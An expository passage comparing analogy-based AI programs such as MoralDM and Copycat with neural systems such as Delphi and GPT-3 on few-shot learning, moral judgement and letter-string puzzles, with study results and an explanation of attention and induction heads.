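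Matrices with multiple-choice answers can also have a shortcut. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and the puzzle's author made each wrong answer by changing one feature: a small black triangle, a large white triangle and a large black square. Three of the four options are large, three are black and three are triangles. Anyone who combines the most common features finds the answer without looking at the grid, and a network trained on thousands of such puzzles could easily learn to do the same. Removing the grid and retesting the network, as the car study did with its whole cars, would reveal this.

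### Learning a character from one drawing

The Omniglot dataset was designed for learning from very few examples. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) describes it as almost the reverse of MNIST, with 1,623 characters and only 20 examples of each. The characters come from 50 real and invented alphabets, and a different person drew each example of a character. In the original test, a program is given one drawing of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and has to find the same character among 20 that someone else drew.

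Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a method for this in *Science* in 2015, called Bayesian program learning. It represents a character as a small program that draws it, stroke by stroke. When it receives an image, it looks for a drawing program that is probable according to Bayes' rule:

*P*(program | image) ∝ *P*(image | program) × *P*(program)

The first factor on the right is high if the program would produce something very like the image, and the second is high if the program draws the way people usually do. For example, two crossing strokes and four strokes that meet in the middle can both produce a plus sign, but people nearly always use two, so the second factor is higher for the two-stroke program. Once the method has found a good program, it can vary the strokes slightly to produce new versions of the character.

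According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, the method matched human performance on a character-matching task after a single example. People also recognised the characters it drew as versions of the original. The method did not use analogy, at least in Gentner's sense, because it infers the strokes that could have made a new character rather than searching for a known character with the same pattern of relations.

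Before programs see the single example, they learn from 30 of the 50 alphabets, which is about 19,000 drawings if those alphabets are of average size. This is much less training data than a large neural network usually receives, but it is very well suited to the task. The researchers also built into their method the idea that characters consist of pen strokes. Chen and colleagues didn't consider this method comparable to their own, because handwriting is easier to recognise from strokes than from images.

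Neural networks can also learn Omniglot characters from few examples, though they tend to need more than one. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, a preprint, reports that a system combining a standard image network with another type of network reached 73 per cent accuracy with five examples per character and 90 per cent with 15.

Bayesian program learning and the analogy programs both describe a picture as parts and relations before they learn anything from it, so this description may matter more for learning from few examples than whether a program then compares cases. The need for such a description also limits where each method works, because people make letters out of strokes, but nobody has an equally good list of parts for butterflies.

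## Moral judgement from eight stories and from more than a million judgements

MoralDM, an SME-based program from Forbus's group, predicts what most people would choose in a moral dilemma. The group had been working on it for at least eight years when Northwestern announced in 2016 that such a program could make moral decisions from "a handful of stories". Delphi, a neural network from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, has a similar aim but was trained on well over a million items. Nobody seems to have run the two on the same dilemmas. They are still easier to compare than MoralDM and AlphaGo, because the answers of both count as right only when they agree with people's.

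### The famine convoy

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues explain MoralDM in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008) using a dilemma from a 1999 psychology experiment. During a famine, a convoy of food trucks is on its way to a refugee camp. Redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people there but cause 100 deaths in the first camp. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy, even though doing so would save far more lives.

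Psychologists explain such choices by protected values, such as not causing a death, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. When a protected value is at stake, people pay less attention to numbers and prefer doing nothing to doing harm.

MoralDM needs the dilemma in formal logic. A person first rewrites the story in simplified English, then a language program translates it into logic, and a person chooses between possible readings where necessary. The translation represents the dilemma as a choice by "you" between giving an order and doing nothing, with the consequences of each option attached.

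The program then adds up the lives for each option. Redirecting the convoy gets 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing gets −900. To decide whether two totals *A* and *B* are close enough for the difference not to matter, it uses the rule

|*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|)

where *k* is between 0 and 1. Totals of 100 and 60 are close if *k* is 0.5, because 40 is less than 50, but not if *k* is 0.1. A higher *k* therefore makes the program less sensitive to numbers, and a protected value raises *k*. In the convoy dilemma it goes from 0 to 1, and MoralDM treats the two totals as close. (The rule as printed can't give that result, since 900 and −900 differ by 1,800 and the right-hand side is at most 900. The program may have compared the totals in some other way.)

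MoralDM picks the option with the higher total if no protected value is at stake or if the totals are far apart. If a protected value is at stake and the totals are close, it picks the option that doesn't violate the value, so it leaves the convoy alone, as most participants did.

MoralDM also uses SME to compare the new dilemma with every one it has already solved. One solved dilemma involves a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year. The same money could save 200 lives in another area, but the first 50 people would then die, and the stored decision is not to move the money. SME matches redirecting the convoy with moving the money, and inaction with inaction, so the candidate inference is to do nothing. MoralDM accepts the inference because the totals counted as close in both dilemmas. When several stored dilemmas pass this test, it chooses the option most of them support. If the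 analogy and the rules give different answers, MoralDM follows the rules.

In the first test, MoralDM made the same choice as most participants in all eight dilemmas. Analogy failed in three of them, once because the memory was still empty and twice because no stored dilemma had a similar causal structure, but the rules gave the right answer each time. In the second test, it got 11 of 12 right, and analogy made up for gaps in the rules. For example, the program had no rule that Israelis may regard land as a protected value, but it found the answer by comparing the case with other dilemmas, such as one in which a nature reserve was protected.

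The second score is probably less impressive than it looks. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, point out that the right answer to most of the group's dilemmas is to do nothing. A program that always did nothing might have got all 12 right.

### Four pairs of similar dilemmas

Blass and Forbus therefore tested a new version of MoralDM on eight harder dilemmas, which resemble the trolley problem and come in four pairs. In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the first version, you could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the second, you could throw one guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted the first action and rejected the second, although the numbers are identical. According to the principle of double effect, harm can be permissible as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not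 as the means of preventing it.

These pairs are difficult for a program that relies on similarity, because the most similar stored case usually has the opposite verdict. Each dilemma matches only three of the other seven in the relevant respect.

For each dilemma, Blass and Forbus trained the program on every selection of the other seven. They compared four ways of finding a precedent. The program could compare the new dilemma with every stored one, retrieve only a few likely candidates, first merge similar dilemmas into generalisations and retrieve from those, or retrieve from both the generalisations and the individual dilemmas.

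In a supplement to the paper, Blass and Forbus report that no method could answer without a matching dilemma in memory, and that all were close to perfect with just one. The chance of having a match therefore largely determines the accuracy:

| Stored dilemmas | Selections with at least one match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 to 7 | 100% |

Using generalisations was exactly as accurate as comparing the new dilemma with every stored one, and both methods reached 100 per cent with seven stored dilemmas. Accuracy with retrieval from separate cases rose to nearly 100 per cent with four stored dilemmas but fell to 75 per cent with seven. Retrieval returns at most three cases at a time and the program retries only once, so misleading cases could crowd out the right one as more are stored. Merging cases into generalisations reduces the weight of details such as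 whether the danger is a bomb or a trolley. These results are good evidence that generalisations help, at least with dilemmas this similar.

The four methods could only give the right answer or no answer, however, so "accuracy" only measures how often they answered. Before accepting a match, the program checks whether any candidate inference contradicts a fact already stored about the new dilemma. If it matches the second bomb dilemma to the first, for example, it infers that the victim's death is not the means of saving the others. That contradicts the stored fact that the death is the means, so the program rejects the match and tries another. The 2008 version had a weaker check, and between 18 and 25 per cent of its decisions by analogy were wrong, depending on how many dilemmas were in memory.

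Blass and Forbus write that the program followed the principle of double effect without anyone giving it the principle, but people had told it which distinctions might matter. Hand-written rules had already worked out whether the harm in each new dilemma was a means to an end, and each training case included a justification that mentioned this fact. In the bomb dilemmas, the two justifications differ only in that respect. The program still had to find which earlier verdict applied.

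### What stood behind the eight stories

In this test, MoralDM had at most seven solved dilemmas to draw on and no earlier training data, so the 2016 release's phrase "handful of stories" fairly describes its task examples.

Its hand-built knowledge was much larger, including 1.2 million facts from Cyc in the 2008 version. Researchers also wrote the rules that recognise protected values, count the people affected and distinguish action from inaction. They corrected some of the translations by hand, for instance by adding that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus. In the earlier test, the language program couldn't translate eight of the 12 dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those themselves.

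Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary. They attribute the good performance with so few cases partly to the simple descriptions, the narrow subject and the ready-made rules. It would be misleading to say that such a program learns morality in general. Someone who wanted it to judge whether to skip a friend's wedding would have to describe the situation formally, make sure Cyc covered it and probably write new rules.

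### Delphi's moral textbook

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built Delphi by fine-tuning a model called UNICORN on a collection of moral judgements, the Commonsense Norm Bank. UNICORN was itself made by fine-tuning T5, a pretrained language model with 11 billion weights, on common-sense questions. A user can type almost any action, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend". Delphi classifies it as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short comment such as "it's rude".

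The Norm Bank contains 1.7 million items, 1.39 million of them for training, but many are variants of the same human judgement. About 87 per cent of the items come from one earlier collection, in which crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday situations, many of them from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers used templates to turn each rule into an average of about five items. They rephrased actions as questions, added background, and reversed judgements to produce false statements. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer no.

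On items that Delphi had not seen in training, Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8 per cent. This appears to be the average of two scores, 91.2 and 94.3 per cent, from crowdworkers who judged whether Delphi's comments were plausible. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 30 examples in its prompt, scored 82.8 per cent on the same measure. When Delphi had to choose between good, discretionary and bad, it matched the label 80.4 per cent of the time. Some of those errors hardly matter, since people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, eating an apple is good or discretionary.

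Delphi did fairly well with surprisingly little of its training data. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 86.9 per cent accuracy with 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or about 1,400 items, and 93.2 per cent with all of them. The pretrained model must have supplied much of what the task required. Variety in the examples also mattered. A set that mixed simple actions with more detailed ones gave 89.7 per cent accuracy, while a set seven times as large with only simple actions gave 87.1 per cent.

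The unseen items came from the same sources and templates as the training data, so they are a weak test of how Delphi handles unfamiliar cases. For a harder test, the researchers wrote new situations by adding or changing details. Delphi's judgement could depend on such details. It disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7 per cent of the 259 situations right, compared with 75.4 per cent for GPT-3 in its better setting.

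Delphi covers far more than MoralDM. The public sent more than four million queries to its online demo, and nobody had to translate them into logic. But Delphi has no way to abstain comparable to MoralDM's failure to find an answer. Delphi's answer "discretionary" is a judgement about the action, not a sign that the model is unsure.

### Small changes in wording

The magazine Nautilus found that Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. A person might defend that distinction, but Delphi's answers on genocide are harder to justify. It classified "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, although it condemned two longer phrasings of the same idea. This inconsistency is unlikely to come from a considered moral view, because the action and its supposed justification are the same in all three phrasings.

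Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for social bias with about 8,000 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from places such as North Korea. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

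This rewording also changes the meaning, since the first version can also be read as a claim about how the world is. Some of the disagreements may therefore reflect real violations of rights. But "should" removes that ambiguity, and Delphi still disagreed with some statements about homeless people and North Koreans, so ambiguity can't explain all of the bias.

Delphi's answers about other cultures were also accurate only in some cases. It correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France but rude in Vietnam. However, it classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

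The researchers asked crowdworkers to correct answers to about 78,000 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and used the corrections to train a new model, Delphi+. Delphi+ made errors on the human rights statements about half as often as Delphi, at rates of 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. More data reduced the bias, just as extra training on circular positions stopped the original attack on KataGo, but both corrections targeted failures that people had already found.

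### Tracing a verdict

*A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) prints MoralDM's main rules and its full reasoning for a sample dilemma. The program's rule-based part needed five high-level rules and one stored fact to solve the convoy dilemma. Someone who disagrees with the decision can find and change the step responsible, such as the one that counts causing a death as a protected value.

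Explicit rules can still be confusing. According to one of the 2008 papers on MoralDM, the program gives more weight to numbers when an action causes harm only indirectly. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues write in *MoralDM*, published the same year, that it gives them less. Either one description is wrong or the program changed between the two papers. A reader who notices the contradiction can look for the answer in the rules.

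Delphi gives no reasons that anyone could check in this way. "It's rude" is another judgement, and its cause is spread over 11 billion weights. Jiang and colleagues tried to make the process more visible in Delphi-Hybrid. Given "mass genocide for greater good", this system generates paraphrases, splits the phrase into parts such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and gets Delphi's judgement of each. It also applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then marks judgements that contradict one another and searches for the set that breaks the fewest constraints. Here it overrules Delphi's neutral verdict and judges the action to be bad.

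Delphi-Hybrid scored 3.7 percentage points higher than Delphi on deliberately difficult queries from the demo and 2 points lower on the Norm Bank. Users can see which judgements and rules produced a result and can edit the rules, but they can't see why Delphi made any individual judgement. Delphi-Hybrid resembles AlphaGo, in which an explicit search corrects a network's guesses. However, Go has exact rules for deciding who won, while Gert's principles need interpretation and can conflict.

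### Whose morality the programs learn

Most of the people whose judgements went into the Norm Bank were educated, white and American. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to this in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, but they mainly argue that a model like Delphi would be "unsafe at any accuracy", however broad its data.

They argue that a description of people's opinions turns into a prescription as soon as a model uses it to judge a new action. Averaging many guesses at an ox's weight works because the ox has a weight that someone can check, but moral questions have no such answer to average towards, and the majority may be prejudiced, as many Europeans are against Roma people. In their view, societies correct such mistakes through debate. Delphi doesn't take part in debate, and nobody is accountable for its verdicts, because no crowdworker gave them.

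Talat and colleagues also question whether all the judgements are moral ones. Delphi classifies drinking soy milk when you are allergic to soy as bad. That is sensible advice, but a person who drinks it anyway hasn't done anything unethical.

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection because moral psychologists dispute whether there is a clear line between moral and social norms. They describe Delphi as a system for predicting the judgements of US participants and say it isn't ready to give people authoritative moral guidance. Learning from many people's judgements, they argue, leaves researchers less room to impose their own values than writing down principles would. They accept that this method also picks up shared prejudices, and follow the philosopher John Rawls in proposing that general principles and judgements about cases should be used to correct each other.

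This only partly answers the objection. Predicting opinions is a legitimate aim, but Delphi's output, "it's wrong", omits whose opinion it is and how many people disagreed. A survey would report that most of a certain group of Americans consider the action wrong. Changing Delphi's output to include this information would be a fairly simple improvement, though it wouldn't settle who is responsible when another program acts on the prediction.

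The same criticism applies to MoralDM, because it also counts the majority's choice as correct, and the participants in a few psychology experiments are a small group to learn morality from. Its advantage is that researchers can represent another group by changing the protected values or the stored stories. Dehghani tested how Iranian and American participants used Iranian moral stories, and simulated the results with MoralDM.

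General-purpose chatbots have since taken on much of the work people might have wanted a separate moral model to do. Jiang and colleagues note that millions of people already use chatbots to help with decisions. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 79.5 per cent on the Norm Bank, well behind Delphi, but much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. Wider training doesn't necessarily remove human bias. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that large language models share people's tendency to blame driverless cars too readily. A model can apparently acquire such a bias from ordinary text, without being trained on a dataset of moral judgements.

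Blass and Forbus's supplement also uses the example of a driverless car. The car is approaching a narrow bridge when a child runs in front of it, and it can either hit the child or swerve off a cliff and kill its passenger. Blass and Forbus think that two decent people could disagree about what the car should do, and that the passenger should decide, not the engineers. A program that learns from a few cases would suit this aim, because each owner could teach it their own norms.

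But the same openness would let owners teach it bad norms. Blass and Forbus write that criminals and psychopaths shouldn't be able to program their machines to pursue their own ends at other people's expense, but they don't say how to prevent it. MoralDM's consistency check wouldn't prevent this, because it tests whether an inference fits the known facts, not whether the norm behind it is acceptable. Delphi has a similar problem. Its developers adapted it to particular moral theories, such as utilitarianism, with only 100 examples for each task, and someone with access to the weights could presumably teach it harmful norms with as few. In MoralDM, a harmful norm would at least be in a stored case or a rule that an inspector could read.

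## Letter-string analogies in Copycat and in large language models

Letter-string puzzles allow a more direct comparison than moral dilemmas, because a hand-built program, people and large language models have all attempted them. In the simplest example, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must change *ijk* in the same way. Almost everyone answers *ijl*, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

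### Puzzles with more than one defensible answer

Douglas Hofstadter devised these letter-string puzzles as a small model of how people see two situations as alike. A single example never settles which rule to apply. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) lists other possible answers to the *ijk* puzzle. The answer *ijd* follows from "replace the last letter with a *d*", and *ijk* from "replace every *c* with a *d*", since *ijk* has no *c*. Both rules turn *abc* into *abd*, but few people find them convincing.

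In harder puzzles, the obvious rule of replacing the last letter with its successor has to change. Applied literally to *iijjkk*, it gives *iijjkl*, which splits a pair of letters. Most people prefer *iijjll*, treating a group of letters the way they treated a single letter in *abc*. Hofstadter calls such a substitution a slippage. For *kji*, whose letters are in reverse alphabetical order, most people change the first letter and answer *lji*, though some prefer *kjh*.

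The puzzle with *xyz* is hard because *z* has no successor. Many people answer *xya*, as if the alphabet were a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell excluded that answer from Copycat, their program for solving these puzzles, because they wanted to study how people get out of a dead end. Other people suggest *xyd*, *xyy* or simply *xy*. Many find *wyz* the most insightful answer, even if they didn't think of it. It treats the two strings as mirror images, with *abc* at the start of the alphabet and *xyz* at the end. The *a* then corresponds to the *z* and the *c* to the *x*, and the direction of movement reverses, so the *x* moves back one letter because the *c* moved forward one.

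### How Copycat works

Unlike the structure-mapping engine, Copycat describes the two cases itself while matching them. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) describes a network of roughly 60 concepts called the Slipnet, which includes every letter as well as *successor*, *leftmost*, *group* and *opposite*. Each concept has an activation, a number that rises when the program finds an instance of it. Activation spreads to neighbouring concepts and fades unless renewed.

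The links between concepts have lengths that change during a run, and a short link makes it easy for one concept to slip into the other. For instance, the link between *leftmost* and *rightmost* is labeled *opposite*, so it shortens when *opposite* becomes active. That is why Copycat rarely reads *ijk* backwards but may do so with *xyz*.

Copycat keeps the three given strings in a workspace, where it also records what it finds. It may record that *b* follows *a*, that *abc* forms a group, or that *c* corresponds to *k*. Small pieces of code called codelets do all this work. One codelet might find a possible relation, a second might estimate how promising it is, and a third might add it to the workspace. Codelets can also break up existing structures to make room for rival ones.

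Each waiting codelet has an urgency, and the program chooses the next one at random, with more urgent codelets more likely to run. If it always chose the most urgent, the others might never run, and the program would miss ideas that look unpromising at first.

A variable called temperature controls how random these choices are. It starts at 100 and falls as codelets build structures that fit together. Hofstadter and Mitchell give the example of a codelet choosing between two objects, one of them twice as salient as the other. At a middling temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose the more salient object. At a high temperature the two are almost equally likely, and at a low one the codelet nearly always chooses the more salient object. Raising the saliences to a power would have this effect. Powers of 0.1, 1 and 5 give the more salient object a chance of 52, 67 and 97 per cent.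 (These powers only illustrate the idea and are not Copycat's own settings.)

Simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method, also uses a temperature, but lowers it on a fixed schedule. In Copycat the temperature depends on how well the current structures fit together, so it can rise again when the fit gets worse.

### A run that ends in *wyz*

In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter trace one run of Copycat on the *xyz* puzzle. At first the codelets find relations between neighbouring letters and match the *c* in *abc* to the *z* in *xyz*, because both are on the right. The temperature falls to 76. The codelets have already found several successor relations, so *successor* is active and the program becomes more likely to find others. A codelet had proposed reading *z* and *y* backwards, but that proposal fails and the forward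 reading replaces it. The temperature is now 71.

Next, the program groups *abc* as a rising sequence and forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". It groups *xyz* in the same way and matches the strings letter by letter. All the letters match, so the temperature drops almost to zero. Then the program tries to apply the rule but fails because *z* has no successor.

This failure raises the temperature back to 100. Competitions between structures become more random, and the match between *a* and *x* breaks. The *z* also becomes highly active because it caused the failure. Its activation spreads to the concept *last in the alphabet* and from there to *first in the alphabet*. After several failed attempts, a codelet proposes matching the *a* in *abc* to the *z* in *xyz*. This requires two slippages, from first to last and from leftmost to rightmost.

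In most runs the program either never makes this match or soon destroys it. In this run the match survives and makes other changes easier. The program begins to read *xyz* from right to left, as a falling sequence, and the temperature drops to 60. Once the remaining letters match, the slippages turn the rule into "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is *wyz*.

At the time, Copycat rarely found *wyz* and more often answered *xyd*, *yyz* or *xyz* unchanged. Mitchell gives exact counts for a different puzzle, *mrrjjj*. Most people change the letters of the last group and answer *mrrkkk*. But the groups have lengths of one, two and three, so one can also lengthen the last group and answer *mrrjjjj*. In 1,000 runs, Copycat answered *mrrkkk* 705 times and *mrrjjjj* only 42 times. The average final temperature was 43 for *mrrkkk* and 21 for *mrrjjjj*, so the rarer answer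 came from a more coherent set of structures. The final temperature gives a rough measure of an answer's quality that doesn't depend on how often the answer occurs.

A reader can follow a Copycat run step by step and see which match led to which answer. But chance affects almost every step, so the record doesn't let the reader predict the next run's answer, which may be different.

### A small world with hand-made concepts

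Copycat has no training data and starts every run from the same state. Its only example of the task is the change from *abc* to *abd*. The rest of its knowledge comes from its designers, who chose the concepts, the links between them and a fixed depth for each concept. Once active, a deep concept such as *opposite* influences the program more than a shallow one such as the letter *a*.

The designers also chose to leave some knowledge out of Copycat. It stores which letters are neighbours, but not that *t* comes eleven letters after *i*. It can count, but is unlikely to use numbers above about three. It has no information about the sounds or shapes of letters, or about words that strings might spell. The version Mitchell described in 2001 also assumes that the example replaces exactly one letter, so it can't describe a change from *abcd* to *abcde*.

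Hofstadter and Mitchell intended the letter-string world to represent larger ones. In their view, *successor* could stand for any relation, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and the same mechanisms should work with other concepts. Related programs have made analogies between objects on a café table and designed letters in different typefaces, which gives the idea some support. But Mitchell acknowledges in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Copycat doesn't learn new concepts or find a relevant case in memory, and that its architecture and settings were complicated and somewhat ad hoc. People would have to build another network of concepts to extend it to a new subject.

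### GPT-3 and 57 students

A large language model has much broader knowledge than Copycat to use on the same puzzles. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested a version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. OpenAI had trained its base model to predict the next token on more than 400 billion tokens of text, then fine-tuned it, partly with human feedback. The researchers compared the model with 57 students on a new set of letter-string puzzles that used six kinds of change.

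| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | *abcd* to *abcde* |
| Move the last letter forward | *abcd* to *abce* |
| Move the first letter back | *bcde* to *acde* |
| Remove a repeated letter | *abbcde* to *abcde* |
| Repair the sequence | *abcwe* to *abcde* |
| Sort the letters | *adcbe* to *abcde* |

In the easiest puzzles, the second string had the same form as the first. In others, solvers also had to generalise, for example from letters to numbers, from single letters to groups, or from forward to backward order. One of the hardest strings, *xlxlxkxkxjxjxixi*, is the backward sequence of pairs *llkkjjii* with an *x* before each letter.

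GPT-3 did better than the students overall, with an odds ratio of 1.76, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If the students had solved half the easiest puzzles, GPT-3 would have solved about 64 per cent. Each added generalisation multiplied GPT-3's odds by 0.51 and the students' by 0.66. Under the same assumption, GPT-3 would lead by 47 to 40 per cent with one generalisation but trail slightly, by 19 to 22 per cent, with three. Webb and colleagues also attribute its lead mainly to the puzzles without any generalisation.

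The types of puzzle that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7. GPT-3 did worse without the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" or when the puzzle was written as a full sentence, but its scores were still within the students' normal range.

The model knew about far more than letters, so it could often apply the change from *abc* to *abd* to a list such as "cold, cool, warm", where the obvious answer replaces "warm" with "hot". Copycat has no concept of hot or cold and couldn't begin the puzzle.

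GPT-3 did less well with analogies between stories. In a test of systematicity that used stories from Gentner's research, students and the model read a story and chose which of two others had the same causal structure. The students clearly did better, and 15 of 54 made no mistakes. When the matching story involved different characters and objects, GPT-3's preference for it was too weak to rule out chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in an initial test, and nearly always chose correctly when the stories had similar characters and objects.

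Another test used a well-known problem about a doctor who must use rays to destroy a tumour without harming the healthy tissue around it. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution only after reading a story about a general who divides his army and attacks a fortress by several roads. When two irrelevant stories were added, GPT-3 missed the solution again until the researchers told it to consider the earlier stories. People make the same mistake, and both they and GPT-3 seem to have more difficulty noticing the useful story than matching it to the problem.

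GPT-3 did poorly on a problem that involved using everyday objects to move gumballs between two bowls. It could list the correspondences with an analogous story about a genie moving jewels, but its own plans made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attribute this to a lack of physical understanding. Their explanation is plausible, and the result shows that a correct mapping isn't enough if the solver can't work out what the mapped actions would do.

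### Unfamiliar alphabets

The alphabet appears many times in ordinary text, so a model trained on such text might solve a letter-string puzzle partly by continuing a familiar sequence. Hodel and West tested this in *Response* (2023), using larger steps between letters and an invented alphabet. GPT-3's accuracy fell significantly for every kind of change except removing a repeated letter, while people's accuracy stayed high. Removing a letter only requires copying the others, without finding a new letter in the alphabet.

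Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this further in 2024 with alphabets in which some letters had changed places, and with sequences of symbols that weren't letters at all. Suppose *e* and *m* trade places:

*a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p q r s t u v w x y z*

In a reordered alphabet where *m* follows *d* and *e* follows *l*, if *abcd* changes to *abcm*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijke*. A solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet would answer *ijkm*. The rule is still to replace the last letter with its successor, and the problem gives the new order.

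According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), people did significantly better than every language model that Lewis and Mitchell tested, and even small changes to the alphabet made the models do significantly worse. Some mistakes came from applying a plausible but unintended rule, such as always replacing the last letter with the same character. In the original puzzle, this rule gives *ijd*, an answer that few people find convincing.

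Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that these puzzles also test counting. To find the second letter after *k* in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to locate *k* in a list and count forward, and models of the time often made mistakes in this for reasons unrelated to analogy. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to count the letters did well on the puzzles.

This reply convincingly defends GPT-4's ability to find the rule, because code can do the counting but gives the right answer only if the model has first worked out what to count and what to change. However, people didn't need code, and in the example with *e* and *m* a solver only has to read off the next letter. Even if the cause is a failure to look up letters, the ability is less useful than the original scores suggested, because it disappears when the alphabet changes.

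Hofstadter and Mitchell avoided such complications by keeping long-distance arithmetic out of Copycat's world, because they considered it too rare in real analogies to be worth modelling. By that standard, puzzles with large steps between letters are a poor test of analogy, but puzzles with a changed alphabet and steps of one are still fair. Copycat can't read the new order in the instructions, as a language model or a student can, so a person would have to rewire its successor links. It should then cope with the changed alphabet, because it stores no memory of the old order that could interfere.

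Lewis and Mitchell extended their tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They kept Webb and colleagues' definition of a correct answer, which rests on the researchers' intuitions about which rule is best. On simple letter strings, people remained accurate when the alphabet was altered or replaced with symbols, while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The difference was smaller on complicated puzzles because both people and models already did badly on the originals. The models also lost accuracy on one of two variants of a number puzzle based on Raven's matrices. On story analogies, the models' choices depended partly on the order of the answers, which didn't affect people in the same way.

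Companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the results don't show what a current model can do. But they illustrate why a score on familiar puzzles isn't enough to compare a model with people. GPT-3 beat the students on the original set, and a test without the unfamiliar alphabets would have missed one of the main differences between them.

### How a model uses an example without training on it

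In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. During pretraining, the network learns procedures for using earlier text to predict what comes next, and an example in the prompt affects what those procedures do.

The most important of these procedures is attention. For every token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, which represents what the token is looking for, a key *k*, which represents what it offers to others, and a value *v*, which it passes on. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

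*w*(*i*,*j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum covers every token *m* that token *i* can attend to. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 1 before the exponential, the first gets 91 per cent of the weight and the others about 4.5 per cent each, so the head passes on mostly the first token's value.

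Two heads in different layers can combine to copy a pattern. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, uses these records to find where the current token appeared earlier, and copies the token that followed it. If a prompt includes "Fluffy chased Squeaky" and later "Fluffy" again, the induction head makes "chased" more likely. It can do this with invented names that never occurred in training, because it compares tokens within the prompt.

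Literal copying can't solve the *ijk* puzzle, since the *l* in the answer isn't in the question. Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models also contain heads that work with more abstract patterns. Suppose a prompt contains "cat dog cat" and "pen cup pen", then "sun hat". The third word repeats the first, whatever the words are. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads represent each word by its role in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next, and later heads retrieve the word with that role, here "sun". When the researchers moved activations from one prompt to another, the answers changed as this account predicts, which is better evidence than a correlation.

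This process has something in common with structure mapping, where two things correspond because they play the same role. Webb and colleagues had already noted that attention compares every pair of tokens for similarity, much as models of analogy compare the items in two cases. They also likened the separation of keys from values to variable binding, in which a role such as "first word" can temporarily stand for any word. They left open whether GPT-3 had developed mechanisms like those in people. The abstraction heads make it more likely that it had, at least for simple patterns.

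To answer *ijl*, however, a model also needs to know what comes after *k*. In ordinary puzzles it can rely on its training for this, but with a changed alphabet it must ignore that knowledge and use the order in the prompt. A model could therefore represent the rule correctly and still give the wrong letter. This would fit the failures Lewis and Mitchell found and the improvement with code, but confirming it would require examining the same models on the same puzzles.

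### One example with very different preparation

The 2016 contrast associated analogy with few examples and deep learning with many. In letter-string puzzles, both systems receive a single example.

| | Copycat | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the task | one changed string | one changed string |
| Earlier training data | none | more than 400 billion tokens |
| Hand-built knowledge | about 60 concepts, their links and depths, and the codelets | a general network design, with no rules for letter strings |

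Copycat and GPT-3 acquired the knowledge they apply to a single example in different ways. Copycat's designers supplied the few concepts it needs, which makes its runs easy to inspect but confines it to strings of letters. Pretraining prepared GPT-3 for stories and word lists as well, but made its performance depend on familiar material such as the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's success with one example counts against the idea that deep learning always needs many examples of each task, though it doesn't show that deep learning needs little data overall.

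In-context learning doesn't by itself let a language model learn incrementally, an ability that Gentner and Forbus count among the advantages of analogy. Webb and colleagues found that once the general's story was no longer in the prompt, GPT-3 returned to its earlier answer to the tumour problem. Copycat doesn't keep anything between runs either, but a program such as SAGE would still have the story the next time it ran.

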